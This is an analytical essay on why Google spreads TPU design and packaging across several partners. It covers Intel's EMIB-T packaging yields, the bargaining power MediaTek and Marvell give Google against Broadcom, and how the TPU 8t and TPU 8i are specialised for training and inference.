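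The technical case for switching is therefore mixed, which makes the shortage a more likely reason for Google's interest. Tom's Hardware suggests that Google may have been unable to get enough CoWoS-L because Nvidia tends to reserve packaging years in advance.

TSMC's Wei said he welcomed EMIB-T and hoped it would succeed, since it would ease the load on TSMC's packaging and help TSMC sell more wafers, which make up most of its business. His statement is unusually good evidence for the second premise because TSMC would lose the packaging orders.

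### What is known about Humufish

Analysts expect Intel to package Humufish, the 8t's successor, which Google is developing with MediaTek. TrendForce reported in December 2025 that Google planned to use EMIB in a 2027 TPU. A later TrendForce report said that by May 2026 the analyst Jeff Pu also expected the chip to use EMIB, and that he dated it to the second half of 2027. Kuo gave the same date, and SemiAnalysis named EMIB-T as the packaging method on 1 July.

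James wrote in June that Google had booked Intel to package more than three million TPUs in 2028. That would be about three-fifths of the nearly five million TPUs that Counterpoint expects MediaTek to ship that year. The two figures may not count the same chips, but they suggest that Intel would be packaging a main product rather than running a small trial.

Google would move only some of its packaging to Intel. Mujtaba relays a report that Broadcom's chip for the same generation would stay with TSMC's packaging. Intel and TSMC would then package different chips, and neither could quickly replace the other. This kind of multi-sourcing gives Google more total capacity but no second source for either chip.

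The public evidence for Intel's role is still indirect. In August, Liu (2026) wrote in *Google, MediaTek embrace advanced packaging diversification* that the TPU "was confirmed" to adopt EMIB. But when Microsoft agreed in November to use EMIB for its own chips, Shilov called Microsoft the first company to commit to the technology publicly. Intel's policy is to let customers announce their own products.

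Intel said at a press briefing on 4 December that its first EMIB-T customer had finished a design and that Intel had begun making the first batches, with a larger increase planned for 2027. It did not name Google. Kwon (2026), in *인텔 "메모리 3사 HBM 검증 완료"…2027년 'EMIB-T' 본격 양산*, lists Amazon Web Services, Cisco and Microsoft as customers of Intel's foundry business. Intel also said it had validated HBM from three makers for these packages. That gives a customer more choice when one maker runs short, though all three sell into the same tight market.

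Google may not be the first EMIB-T customer. If Humufish is the ninth-generation TPU that MediaTek will reportedly send to the foundry in January 2027, its design was still unfinished when Intel's first customer completed its own. That customer would then be another company, unless the reports are wrong about the date or the chip.

Intel's new package is about 120 millimetres on each side and can hold chips and memory with a combined area of nine reticles. Intel says no other company has started making packages of that size. Wei said in October that only TSMC had packages of five reticles in volume production. Both claims can be true, since Intel has made only its first batches. The companies also measure size differently, as GeekRadar's *Intel’s 120 mm AI package makes room for memory from three suppliers* (2026) points out. Intel counts the area of the chips and memory, while TSMC counts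 the area of the interposer underneath.

Intel also plans to invest about $2.7 billion over two years in equipment for its packaging complex in Penang, Malaysia, where the new advanced packaging plant is 99% built. This would add lines outside both TSMC and Taiwan, which the supply argument requires. The number of TPUs they add depends on how many packages work.

### What eight points of yield are worth

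Kuo wrote in May that EMIB-T had reached a 90% yield in technology validation, the tests that come before production. Intel uses an older, simpler kind of packaging as its benchmark, and yields for that are generally above 98%. TSMC is also targeting yields of at least 98% for its large CoWoS packages in 2026.

To raise the yield from 90% to 98%, Intel would have to eliminate four out of every five failures, cutting them from 100 to 20 per 1,000 packages. Each failure can waste the package's compute chips and HBM, because these expensive parts are made and tested before assembly. Kuo thinks this improvement is harder than getting from the start of the project to 90%.

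At Google's reported volumes, the losses would be large. To end up with three million working TPUs, Intel would have to assemble about 3.33 million packages at a 90% yield, but only 3.06 million at 98%. The lower yield would use up chips and memory for about 270,000 more TPUs. If each had eight HBM stacks, as Ironwood does, that would take nearly 2.2 million extra stacks during a memory shortage.

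Whether a cheaper packaging method saves money also depends on its yield. If the contents of a package cost *K*, the packaging costs *p* and the yield is *y*, each working package costs (*K* + *p*)/*y*. Suppose the contents cost $10,000 and CoWoS packaging costs $1,000. At a 98% yield, each working package costs about $11,220. To match that at a 90% yield, Intel could charge only about $100 for packaging. These prices are invented, but the result is similar whenever the contents cost far more than the packaging.

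Google might accept the loss if it couldn't get enough CoWoS at any price. A packaging line with a 90% yield still produces 900 TPUs from 1,000 sets of parts that would otherwise go unpackaged. But once wafers or memory become the scarcest input, each failure loses Google a TPU that TSMC could probably have packaged successfully.

Intel hasn't disclosed the share of working packages at the new size. It told reporters that substrate yield was above its year-end target, which is encouraging but doesn't measure how many finished packages work. If a factory finds a bad substrate before mounting the chips, it loses only the substrate. Kuo's figure isn't a production forecast either, and Humufish's specifications weren't final when Kuo wrote. Kuo was positive about Intel's packaging in the long term but cautious about the next few years.

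The uncertainty can also reduce the number of wafers Google gets. According to Kuo, TSMC was still deciding how much advanced capacity to give Humufish in the second half of 2027, partly because it didn't know how many packages Intel could finish. TSMC doesn't want to use scarce capacity on chips that then sit in storage. Unless Intel shows early that it can finish enough packages, Google might gain packaging capacity but get fewer wafers.

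Substrates could cause a further bottleneck. Kuo advises watching them alongside EMIB-T, because Intel needs both. A package measuring 120 by 120 millimetres takes 2.25 times the area of one measuring 80 by 80, so a factory gets fewer substrates from each panel. Broadcom is also short of substrates and expects some relief from a plant in Singapore in its 2027 financial year. Google would still depend on the substrate market if it moved a TPU from TSMC to Intel.

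SemiAnalysis expects that if Intel is late, Google will fall back on CoWoS, which is already scarce. In October, an analyst asked Wei whether TSMC would take on such work if a competitor couldn't deliver. Wei didn't answer directly but said that TSMC's first priority was getting customers' products to market. Even with TSMC's help, Google would have to redesign the connections under the chips and secure CoWoS capacity.

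### Which risks several partners reduce

Having more partners protects Google best against the failure of a single design. Suppose each chip has a 10% chance of being a year late, and that the delays are independent. If Google puts all its orders into one chip, it has a 10% chance of getting nothing new that year. If it splits them equally between two, that chance falls to 1%, but the chance that at least one is late rises to 19%. On average Google still loses 10% of its planned TPUs, but it can manage losing half of them more easily than losing them all.

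Google can also lower the average loss if it can order more of the chip that works. TSMC could use the wafers reserved for a late TPU to make another TPU on the same process, although the two chips might need different packaging and memory. The delays wouldn't be fully independent, because Google designs much of the architecture and software for every TPU, and a mistake there could delay all its partners' chips at once.

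Having several partners also helps Google if one of them changes its priorities. In a shortage, Broadcom may assign its engineers and reserved capacity to the larger orders it expects from Anthropic and OpenAI, even though it has good reason to keep Google satisfied. MediaTek already works on TPUs, so Google could take a new design there instead. AMD would be another option, but it sells AI chips that compete with the TPU and might well put its own products first in a shortage.

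Google would still depend on Taiwan if it added a new designer or used Intel's packaging. TSMC plans to build 13 new plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next several years, and five or six elsewhere, so about 70% of the new sites are planned for the island. Even TPUs packaged by Intel may use Taiwanese parts. Wccftech's *Intel’s EMIB-T Packaging Pulls Two More Taiwanese Suppliers Into Google’s TPU Orbit* relays a rumour that capacitors from the Taiwanese firm AP Memory play a key role in MediaTek's TPU design.

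The dependence could shrink if TSMC made the TPU's chips in Arizona and Intel packaged them in Malaysia or the United States. TSMC's Arizona factory is due to start 3-nanometre production at about the time Humufish is expected, but there is no public sign that Google has reserved wafers there for it. Without them, a long stoppage in Taiwan would leave Intel with no TPU chips to package.

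## Bargaining power: what a second designer does to the first one's price

A second designer can save Google money even if it brings no extra wafers, packaging or memory. If Google can give the work to another company, the first designer may lower its price to keep it. This explanation fits MediaTek well, since it reportedly accepts much lower margins than Broadcom, but it fits AMD less well because nothing suggests that AMD would be cheap.

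### Why a sole partner can charge more

Several companies can compete for a chip design job before it starts, but once work is under way, the customer is largely tied to the one it chose. The partner's engineers learn the customer's architecture, and the partner's circuit blocks become part of the layout, so a rival that could have matched the price at the start would now be years behind. The economist Oliver Williamson called this change the "fundamental transformation" in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985).

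TMTPost's *博通 AVGO：追不上英伟达，反遭 “小弟” 围猎？*, a July 2026 analysis by Dolphin Research, uses Amazon's Trainium3 to estimate that a custom chip takes about three years to go from concept to volume shipments, and that the customer settles on its partners about 18 months before launch. If a partner raises the price of next year's chip, Google therefore can't move that chip to another company. It can only buy more of a different chip already in production, or give the partner less work in a later generation.

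According to Dolphin, Broadcom also refuses to license its fastest SerDes, the circuits that carry data between chips, for any chip it doesn't take through production itself. A customer that leaves Broadcom has to replace those circuits as well as the engineers. Amazon can do this fairly easily because its Trainium chips communicate over PCIe, a standard connection for which several companies sell circuits. Google designed its own links between TPUs, and Dolphin sees no standard commercial substitute for the SerDes they need.

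Broadcom depends on Google too, since it can't sell a half-finished TPU layout to Meta. Both companies would lose if they stopped working together, so they have to bargain over how to share the gain from continuing.

### The price with and without a rival

A simple formula shows what a rival changes. Let *c* be the supplier's cost per chip and *v* the most the chip is worth to the buyer. At any price between the two, both sides gain, and the total gain is *v* − *c*. Let *b* be the supplier's bargaining strength, meaning the share of that gain it can keep, from 0 to 1. With no rival, the price is

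price = *c* + *b*(*v* − *c*)

Now suppose another company offers a comparable chip at price *r*, and that switching would cost the buyer *s* per chip in redesign, testing and delay. The buyer would never pay the first supplier more than *r* + *s*, so that sum replaces *v*:

price = *c* + *b*(*r* + *s* − *c*)

This holds as long as *r* + *s* lies between *c* and *v*. If the sum is below *c*, the buyer switches, because the first supplier would lose money by matching the offer.

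In an example with invented numbers, a chip costs Broadcom $6,000 to supply and is worth $15,000 to Google, and the two companies have equal bargaining power, so *b* is 0.5. Without a rival, the price is $10,500. If MediaTek offers a comparable chip for $7,000 and switching would cost Google $1,000 a chip, Broadcom's price falls to $7,000. Google then saves $3,500 a chip without moving any orders, and Broadcom's profit per chip drops from $4,500 to $1,000.

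The saving is *b*(*v* − *r* − *s*), so it shrinks as switching gets more expensive. If switching cost $5,000 instead of $1,000, Broadcom could still charge $9,000. Refusing to license the SerDes therefore helps Broadcom even when no customer leaves.

Not all economists would use the second formula. Another theory holds that a rival offer matters only if it beats the price the buyer would have negotiated without it. The price is then the lower of $10,500 and *r* + *s*, which is $8,000 here. If switching to the rival would cost a total of $11,000, this theory predicts no price cut, whereas the formula predicts a cut to $8,500. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested both in *An Outside Option Experiment*, in which pairs of people divided a small sum of money, and the results fitted the theory better than the formula. Chip contracts are much more complicated, but the experiment gives reason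 to doubt that an expensive rival would lower the price much.

Google can also use Nvidia's GPUs, and their price limits how much it would pay for a TPU. Broadcom's Hock Tan told analysts in September that a custom accelerator costs less than half as much as a GPU, according to StatementDog. Tan was promoting his own product, but if he is roughly right, the difference leaves Google and its partners a lot of money to bargain over.

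### Whether the saving pays for a second design

The research firm International Business Strategies estimates that designing a large chip costs about $590 million on a 3-nanometre process and about $725 million on a 2-nanometre process. At the hypothetical saving of $3,500 a chip, Google would recover the 2-nanometre design cost after about 207,000 chips.

Google buys far more than that. Kuo reported in November that Google had cut its planned 2027 shipments of Broadcom's TPU 8i family by about a million chips, or 20%, which implies an original plan of about five million. Spread over five million chips, $725 million comes to $145 each, so a small price concession from Broadcom would cover it.

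These estimates are for a generic chip, and Google does part of the design work itself whichever partner it uses. They also leave out the extra work for Google's own engineers.

The second design may not be an extra cost for Google. Google wanted separate chips for training and inference in the eighth generation, so it would have paid for two designs even with a single partner. Giving one of them to MediaTek adds little expense beyond coordination. However, a training chip is an imperfect replacement for an inference chip, which weakens Google's threat to switch partners.

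### IBM, Intel and AMD

In the strict sense, a second source makes the same part as the first. The best-known example is AMD itself. IBM chose Intel's 8088 processor for the personal computer it launched in 1981 but insisted on a second manufacturer. In 1982 Intel and AMD signed a ten-year technology exchange agreement, and AMD made compatible versions of Intel's processors. A computer maker could then buy from either company without changing its machine or software, so *s* was close to zero.

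The arrangement lasted only as long as Intel needed it. By 1985, when Intel launched the 386, software for its processors was so widespread that computer makers could hardly switch away from them. Intel declined to give AMD the design. AMD went to arbitration and developed its own version, but didn't begin selling it until 1991, which left Intel with very little competition for more than five years. In *Advanced Micro Devices v. Intel* (1994), the Supreme Court of California upheld an arbitrator's award that gave AMD rights to the Intel technology in its own 386.

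Google is in a better position than IBM was, because it owns the TPU's architecture, and Broadcom can't stop it from giving the next design to MediaTek. But IBM could swap one maker's processor for the other's at once. Google's partners make different chips with different layouts, and each chip has only one supplier, so Google can't take a finished Broadcom design to MediaTek and ask for a lower price. It can still threaten to change the mix of chips it buys, or to choose another partner next time.

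### What economists say about second sources

*Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* (Farrell and Gallini, 1988) explains why a company might create its own competitor, as Intel did in 1982. A customer often has to spend money on other things, such as software or a new machine, before it can use a product. Once it has done so, a sole supplier can raise the price. A customer that expects this won't buy.

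In the earlier example, suppose the buyer must first spend $6,000 per chip to prepare. With a sole supplier, it would pay $10,500 for a chip worth $15,000. The remaining $4,500 wouldn't cover the preparation, so the buyer doesn't buy and the supplier earns nothing. With a second source, the price falls to $7,000, which leaves $8,000, so the buyer goes ahead and the first supplier earns $1,000 a chip. A long-term contract can offer similar protection if it fixes the price in advance, though Broadcom and Google haven't published the prices in theirs.

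In *Second Sourcing and the Experience Curve*, Anton and Yao (1987) studied a different problem, in which the buyer doesn't know the supplier's costs. In their model, a government buys a new weapon from the company that developed it, then lets another company bid for the remaining production. The developer has an advantage because its costs fall with experience, but it also has a reason to exaggerate those costs. The best contract makes the developer reveal its true costs, partly through the government's credible threat to stop production and use an older system, even a more expensive one.

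Google has a similar problem with a finished chip, because it sees a single price for silicon, packaging, memory and design work. It learns what another company charges for some of these by working with MediaTek, and what memory costs by buying its own. It can use both facts in its next negotiation with Broadcom, even if it never gives MediaTek the chip being negotiated.

The strongest case for staying with one supplier is in *Second Sourcing* (Riordan and Sappington, 1989), which shows that a developer who may lose the production orders has less reason to invest in a good design. The buyer may pay a lower price for a worse product, so committing to a single source can be the better choice. Broadcom might put its best engineers on OpenAI's chip rather than the TPU. The risk is smaller for circuits such as SerDes, which Broadcom can use for other customers, and greater for work that is useful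 only in a TPU.

### What Broadcom and MediaTek charge

Neither company publishes its prices or margins for the TPU. Broadcom's chip division as a whole had a gross margin of about 67% in the quarter it reported in September. Its finance chief, Amie Thuener, first said 76% but corrected herself later in the same call. The corrected figure is consistent with Broadcom's company-wide margin of 75%, which is the weighted average of 67% on $20.8 billion of chip revenue and 94% on $8.8 billion of software revenue.

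The margin on custom accelerators is probably lower, because Thuener said they were pulling the company's average down. Accelerators made up 73% of Broadcom's $16.7 billion in AI revenue, or about $12.2 billion. If its other chips earned margins of 75% to 85%, which is a guess, the accelerators earned 54% to 61%. That would still leave plenty of room for a price cut, though the estimate covers several customers and Google may pay less than the others.

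Broadcom forecast a gross margin of 73% for the quarter that ended around the beginning of November, down from 78% a year earlier. Thuener attributed the fall to the growing share of accelerators in its sales and the growing amount of memory in them, so it isn't good evidence that MediaTek has forced Broadcom's prices down. Suppose a chip sells for $10,000 and costs $4,000 to make, a margin of 60%. If Broadcom adds $3,000 of memory and passes it on at cost, it still makes $6,000, but its margin falls to 46%. Tan told analysts to "stop focusing on gross margin" and look at operating margin, which Broadcom expected to be the same as a year earlier.

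Dolphin cites industry reports that Broadcom adds a 15–20% mark-up to the high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging it buys for the TPU. If these cost $4,000 a chip (an invented figure), the mark-up would be $600 to $800 a chip, or $2.4 billion to $3.2 billion on four million chips.

Part of Broadcom's mark-up on memory pays for the memory lost in failed packages. A mark-up of about 2% would cover that loss at a yield of 98%, and about 11% would cover it at 90%. Broadcom also has to finance the parts before Google pays for the finished chip. But at the yields TSMC is aiming for, a mark-up of 15–20% looks like much more than Broadcom needs to cover the lost memory.

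MediaTek reportedly charges much less than Broadcom. TBPN Digest's *Dylan Patel on Google's TPU going external* (2025) summarises an interview in which Patel, of SemiAnalysis, said that MediaTek takes significantly lower margins and doesn't mark up memory the way Broadcom does. Dolphin cites JPMorgan research that put MediaTek's solution 40–50% below Broadcom's.

The JPMorgan figure may exaggerate what Google saves, because the two companies sell different things. Suppose Broadcom charges $10,000 for a finished chip that includes $4,000 of memory, and MediaTek charges $5,500 for one without. MediaTek's price is 45% lower, but Google still has to buy the memory, so it saves only $500. MediaTek's chip is also simpler. Dolphin describes it as having one compute die and six stacks of HBM, against two compute dies and eight stacks in Broadcom's. (Dolphin has the names of the two chips the wrong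 way round, but eight stacks of the usual 36 gigabytes match the 288 gigabytes in the TPU 8i.)

Google could also have avoided the memory mark-up without a second designer if Broadcom had let Google buy the HBM itself. Because MediaTek is willing to allow this, Google has a much better argument for asking Broadcom to do the same. Nobody has shown publicly that Broadcom lowered a TPU price in response.

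### A test of the threat in November 2026

Kuo's report is the best evidence so far that Google can move orders between its partners. According to Kuo, as reported in Sina's *郭明錤：谷歌将明年博通设计TPU出货量下调20%，计划增加联发科份额* (2026), the cut to Broadcom's orders fell mainly on the expensive TPU 8i Max, and Google planned to buy more of MediaTek's TPU 8t but hadn't decided how many. CFi.CN's *谷歌砍博通2027年AI芯片大单 增长前景承压* (2026) attributes a one-day fall of about 12% in Broadcom's shares mainly to this news.

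Price may have had little to do with the decision. Kuo's explanation is that Google is short of chip capacity and data-centre power and is prioritising the development of its most advanced models. A company with that priority would want more training chips regardless of who designed them. But Google made the largest cut to the most expensive version, and CFi.CN describes the 8t as cheaper.

Whatever the motive, Broadcom now has a reason to believe that Google will buy less from it if Google has a better use for the money, and that belief gives Google leverage in a negotiation. TechNews' *博通坦言 TPU 丟單，客戶 Google 朝供應商多元化發展* (2026) reports that by June the investment bank Macquarie had concluded, from Tan's remarks about Google's other suppliers, that Broadcom was gradually losing part of its TPU share. Kuo added an estimate of how many chips were involved.

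### Marvell's agreement and warrant

Marvell's agreement with Google gives a much clearer view of what a supplier will offer to get into the TPU programme, because Marvell had to disclose its main terms. According to Marvell's *Form 8-K* (2026), the two companies signed on 29 July 2026. The agreement covers "custom silicon programs that attach to the TPU ecosystem", including five kinds of chip:

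- AI inference accelerators
- storage controllers
- network interface controllers, which connect a server to the network
- memory interface controllers
- near-memory compute, which does some calculations close to where the data are stored

On 18 August Marvell gave Google a warrant to buy up to 58,970,907 Marvell shares at $206.58 each. Buying them all would cost Google about $12.2 billion and give it about 7% of the company, according to Futurum's *Marvell Attaches Across Google's TPU Stack With a Warrant Vesting Toward $120B* (2026). Google can buy the shares only as they vest, and it has until 18 August 2033 to do so.

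A small part, 1,360,867 shares, vests over the first year whether or not Google buys any chips. The other 57,610,040 vest in 240 tranches. Marvell's *Warrant to Purchase Common Stock* (2026) sets each tranche at 240,042 shares, except the last, which has 40 fewer. Google earns a tranche for each additional $500 million of revenue Marvell receives from qualifying products between 1 August 2026 and 29 January 2033.

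Google would have to spend $120 billion, in 240 tranches of $500 million, for every share to vest. That total is not an order. Marvell calls the purchases "discretionary" in its filing, and Futurum points out that Marvell disclosed no minimum volume and no exclusivity. If Google spent $10 billion, 20 tranches would vest, and if it spent nothing, it would get only the small part that vests with time.

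Reaching the full $120 billion would take more than $18 billion a year for six and a half years. Marvell is aiming for just over $10 billion of custom-chip revenue from all its customers in its 2029 financial year. Futurum suggests the companies set the ceiling so high so that Google wouldn't run out of tranches to earn.

A chip counts toward the warrant only if Marvell developed it for Google under a written agreement and Google has the right to decide whether Marvell can sell it to anyone else. That right must cover the whole chip, not just a feature of it. Google therefore earns nothing for buying Marvell's standard networking parts, unless the two companies agree otherwise. Purchases by third parties that Google authorises can count, which could matter if other companies install TPUs. The warrant names one custom product, Kestrel, but doesn't describe it.

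For Google, the warrant works like a discount whose size depends on Marvell's share price. If the price is *P*, each tranche is worth 240,042 × (*P* − $206.58), or nothing if *P* is below $206.58.

| Marvell share price | Gain per share | Value of one tranche | Rebate on $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $206.58 or less | none | none | none |
| $230, roughly the price after the announcement | $23.42 | $5.6 million | 1.1% |
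| $329.88, the high of June 2026 | $123.30 | $29.6 million | 5.9% |

The warrant lets Google take fewer shares instead of paying $206.58 a share in cash. At a share price of $230, it would get about 24,400 shares for one tranche, worth the same $5.6 million. The table slightly understates the value, because Google can hold vested rights until 2033 and wait for a higher price.

The discount reduces existing shareholders' stake in Marvell instead of using the company's cash, and it grows if Google's orders push up the share price. AMD had already done something similar in October 2025, when it gave OpenAI warrants on up to 160 million shares, which vest as OpenAI installs six gigawatts of AMD's chips. If AMD and Google sign a TPU contract, a similar warrant would not be surprising.

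Futurum argues that the Marvell deal gives Google "a second source and pricing power over Broadcom". That is true only for products that Broadcom also sells. An inference accelerator from Marvell would compete directly with the TPU 8i, and Marvell's network controllers could replace some of the parts that Broadcom supplies for Google's racks. A storage controller would not help Google bargain over a TPU. The agreement also shows how keen Marvell was to win the work, since it offered a 7% stake in itself without a guaranteed order in return.

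### Why Broadcom may not need to give way

Broadcom's long-term agreement with Google limits Google's ability to threaten to leave. Google can still reduce what it buys above its commitment, as Kuo says it has, and it can award later designs to other companies. But MediaTek was already working on the TPU 8t when Google signed the agreement in April 2026. If competition from MediaTek helped Google get a better price from Broadcom, the agreement may already include some of that benefit.

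Broadcom also has other customers for almost everything it can make. It expects Anthropic to install one gigawatt of TPUs in 2026, and the table shows the plans for the next two years. Rasgon added up the figures for all six of Broadcom's accelerator customers, and Tan accepted the totals, though some of that capacity may come late.

| Planned installations, in gigawatts | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
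| Anthropic | 5 | 10 |
| OpenAI | 1.3 | more than 5 |
| All six customers | about 10 | about 20 |
| Left for Google, Meta and two others | less than 4 | about 5 or less |

Google would therefore account for less than two-fifths of the planned capacity in 2027 and no more than about a quarter in 2028. Tan still expects Google's own orders to grow, but with a quarter of the business, Google would have less leverage over its supplier than if it accounted for nearly all of it.

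In a shortage, demand from other customers can eliminate the price cut. Suppose Anthropic would pay $9,000 for the same chip and Broadcom can't make enough for both. Broadcom then has no reason to sell to Google for less than $9,000, even though the chip costs only $6,000 to make. Google could get MediaTek's chip for $8,000, including the cost of switching, so it would save money by moving its orders, but Broadcom's price wouldn't fall. Tan has said that demand exceeds Broadcom's forecast for 2027, so this may be close to the real situation.

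Relying on Anthropic also has risks for Broadcom, so it has reason to keep Google satisfied even as a smaller customer. Anthropic and OpenAI need outside money for their data centres, whereas Tan said the other four customers, including Google, can pay for their own. Broadcom has set up a financing scheme with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone that is meant to support more than 20 gigawatts for Anthropic and OpenAI by the end of 2028. The first part, $35 billion for one gigawatt at Anthropic, closed in June. Broadcom may guarantee investors some of the equipment's later value, and an analyst on the September call put its maximum exposure on that first part at about $29 billion.

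Most of what Anthropic buys from Broadcom is also Google's design. If Broadcom had a serious dispute with Google, it could put supply to both its largest and third-largest customers at risk. The terms on which Google lets Broadcom sell TPUs to Anthropic aren't public, so it's hard to know how much leverage this gives Google, but it could be more than Google gets from threatening to go to MediaTek.

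### Whether the rival can deliver

The bargaining formula assumes that the rival's chip will arrive and work. Let *q* be the probability that it does. Suppose Google pays the switching cost *s* in any case, pays *r* only if the chip arrives, and gets nothing if it doesn't. Leaving Broadcom is then worth *q*(*v* − *r*) − *s* to Google on average. That amount comes off the gain the two companies have to share, so Broadcom's price is *c* + *b*(*v* − *c* − [*q*(*v* − *r*) − *s*]). The invented numbers from before give these prices:

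| Chance that the rival delivers | Broadcom's price |
|---|---|
| 100% | $7,000 |
| 80% | $7,800 |
| 50% | $9,000 |
| 12.5% or less | $10,500 |

A rival with an even chance of failing saves Google less than half as much as one that is certain to succeed. This is why Tan keeps talking about execution. In June he said that Broadcom delivered "vastly superior technology and execution compared to other alternatives", according to a transcript from VectorShift. In September he made the same point by comparing Broadcom's shipping dates with MediaTek's. Both times he was telling investors, and Google, that the rival's chance of success, *q*, is low.

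This view has some independent support. Dolphin wrote in July that MediaTek's project had been delayed several times even though its chip was the easier one. TBPN Digest reports that Patel called MediaTek a credible but clearly inferior networking partner and thought the engineering effort needed to make the relationship work added to the risks for the whole eighth generation.

Google also learns how good MediaTek is by buying from both companies. If the TPU 8t enters mass production in the fourth quarter of 2026 as planned, Google will have much more bargaining power when it negotiates the tenth generation than it had for the eighth. A long delay to the ninth generation would reduce that power again.

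### What AMD would add

If MediaTek were certain to deliver, another bidder would lower Broadcom's price only by offering a better deal than MediaTek. AMD seems unlikely to do that, because it needs its engineers for its own AI chips. A design-service firm such as GUC or Alchip would be a more obvious choice for a low bid. AMD would be more useful as insurance against MediaTek failing. If each had a 50% chance of delivering a comparable chip, and their problems were unrelated, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 75%, but Google would have to pay for both designs.

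AMD could also help Google bargain with MediaTek. As MediaTek wins more of the ninth-generation work, its engineers and circuits will become harder to replace, and it will have less reason to keep its margins low. Google may be able to ask MediaTek, Broadcom and AMD for competing bids on a hybrid TPU.

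## Specialisation: does each kind of AI work need its own chip and its own partner?

Explanations of Google's supplier list often claim both that different kinds of AI work need different chips and that different chips need different design partners. Google's specifications support the first claim, though its training and inference chips differ less than their names suggest. The evidence for the second is much weaker. Google has made several TPU variants without hiring another designer, and when it did hire one, MediaTek, it gave that company the chip that seemed to suit it less.

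### What each kind of work demands

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each a word or part of one. It first processes the whole input, a stage called prefill, and then generates the answer one token at a time, a stage called decode. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) compares prefill to training, because in both the chip can work on many tokens at once and arithmetic often limits its speed. In decode, each token depends on the one before, so the chip has little to calculate at each step and spends most of its time waiting for data from memory.

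In both phases the chip keeps a key-value (KV) cache, a store of intermediate results, so that it doesn't have to process the earlier text again for every new token. The cache grows with the length of the text. For Llama 3 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights, *SAGA* (2026) puts the cache at about 10.7 gigabytes for 32,000 tokens, or roughly 24,000 words.

Agents need much more of this memory because every tool result adds to the text. *Lachesis* (2026) found that the longest context in an agent workload was 29 times as long as the longest in an ordinary chatbot workload. An agent that delegates work to other agents also needs several caches at the same time. The demand is also hard to predict. In tests on an Nvidia GPU, *KAIROS* (2026) found that many agents finished quickly but some needed thousands of turns, and that each agent's cache disappeared all at once when the agent finished.

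Inference also changes the demands on the network. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so the chips that share it exchange small messages for every token. The delay of each message matters more than the total bandwidth. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts", in which only a few of many sub-networks process each token. These sub-networks are spread across the chips, so any chip may have to send a token to any other.

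| Work | Arithmetic | Memory capacity | Memory speed | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Often the limit | High, but spread over thousands of chips | Less critical | Large transfers, so bandwidth matters most |
| Prefill | Often the limit | Grows with the input | Less critical | Depends on how many chips share the model |
| Decode | Mostly idle | Weights plus a cache for every user | Usually the limit | Small, frequent messages, so delay matters most |
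| Long agent tasks | Needed in bursts, as tool results arrive | Highest and least predictable | Rises only moderately, according to *MemExplorer* (2026) | Delays add up over many steps |

### How TPU 8t and TPU 8i differ

Google decided in 2024 to develop separate chips for training and inference, according to i-SCOOP's report of remarks by Amin Vahdat, Google's chief infrastructure technologist. Earlier inference chips were mostly smaller versions of training chips. As late as January 2026, Ma and Patterson, both at Google, wrote that nobody had yet designed a GPU or TPU solely for running language models.

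Gupta and Mugazambi give these figures for the two chips. FP4 means numbers stored in four bits, and a petaflop is a million billion operations a second.

| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i | 8i compared with 8t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak FP4 arithmetic | 12.6 petaflops | 10.1 petaflops | 20% less |
| HBM capacity | 216 GB | 288 GB | 33% more |
| HBM speed | 6,528 GB/s | 8,601 GB/s | 32% more |
| On-chip memory | 128 MB | 384 MB | three times as much |
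| Network | 3D torus | Boardfly | fewer steps between chips |
| Active chips in a pod | 9,600 | up to 1,024 | about a ninth as many |

The differences go in the expected direction, but those in arithmetic and HBM are moderate. On-chip memory and the network differ much more.

In the 8t's torus, a message travels at most halfway round the ring in each of three directions. For 1,024 chips arranged 8 by 8 by 16, that is 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 steps. Boardfly puts four chips on a board and eight boards in a group, then connects up to 36 groups with direct long-distance links, so no message needs more than seven steps. Google says this cuts delays by up to half in communication-heavy work. Boardfly gives up some total bandwidth in return, according to *Google Splits Its TPU Line to Enter the Era of Agentic Silicon* (Burke, 2026). The links run at the same speed on both chips, 19.2 terabits a second per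 chip, according to Google for the 8i and *Google’s TPU Strategy Offers a Clearer View of the Next AI Bottleneck* (Bajarin, 2026) for the 8t.

The chips also contain different helper circuits. The 8t has SparseCores, which fetch scattered entries from large tables. The 8i instead has a Collectives Acceleration Engine (CAE), which combines partial results from different cores. Google says the CAE cuts the delay of that step by up to a factor of five.

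### Why memory speed limits text generation

To generate one token, a chip has to read all the weights the model uses from memory. Let *P* be the number of weights, *w* the bytes per weight, *B* the memory speed and *F* the arithmetic speed. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the two jobs take

reading time = *Pw*/*B*

arithmetic time = 2*P*/*F*

At four bits per weight, Llama 3 70B takes up 35 gigabytes. To generate each token for a single user, the TPU 8i has to read all the weights, which takes 4.1 milliseconds at 8,601 gigabytes per second. The 140 billion operations take only 0.014 milliseconds. The arithmetic units would therefore be idle more than 99% of the time, and a chip with twice the arithmetic speed would generate text no faster.

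Serving many users together helps because the chip can read each weight once and use it for all of them. Reading and arithmetic would take equal time at about 294 users on the 8i and 483 on the 8t. But each user also needs a KV cache of 10.7 gigabytes, and only 23 of these fit beside the model in the 8i's memory and 16 in the 8t's, so the memory fills long before there are enough users to keep the arithmetic units busy. The chip also has to read every user's cache for each new token, so each extra user adds to the reading.

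| Llama 3 70B, 32,000 tokens per user | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| Time to process one user's input | 0.36 seconds | 0.45 seconds |
| Users whose caches fit | 16 | 23 |
| Tokens a second, all users together | about 505 | about 700 |

On these figures, the 8i generates about 39% more text, but the 8t takes 20% less time to process the input. The figures are upper limits, because they assume that both chips run at full speed and ignore some of the arithmetic and all of the communication. Compressing the cache would also make room for more users. Still, the figures suggest that the training chip is better for processing the input and the inference chip for generating text.

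Some companies use different machines for prefill and decode. Amazon runs prefill on its own Trainium3 chips and decode on machines from the chipmaker Cerebras, according to *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026). Amazon's arrangement differs from Google's because Cerebras had already designed its chip, while Google's partners help build chips to Google's architecture.

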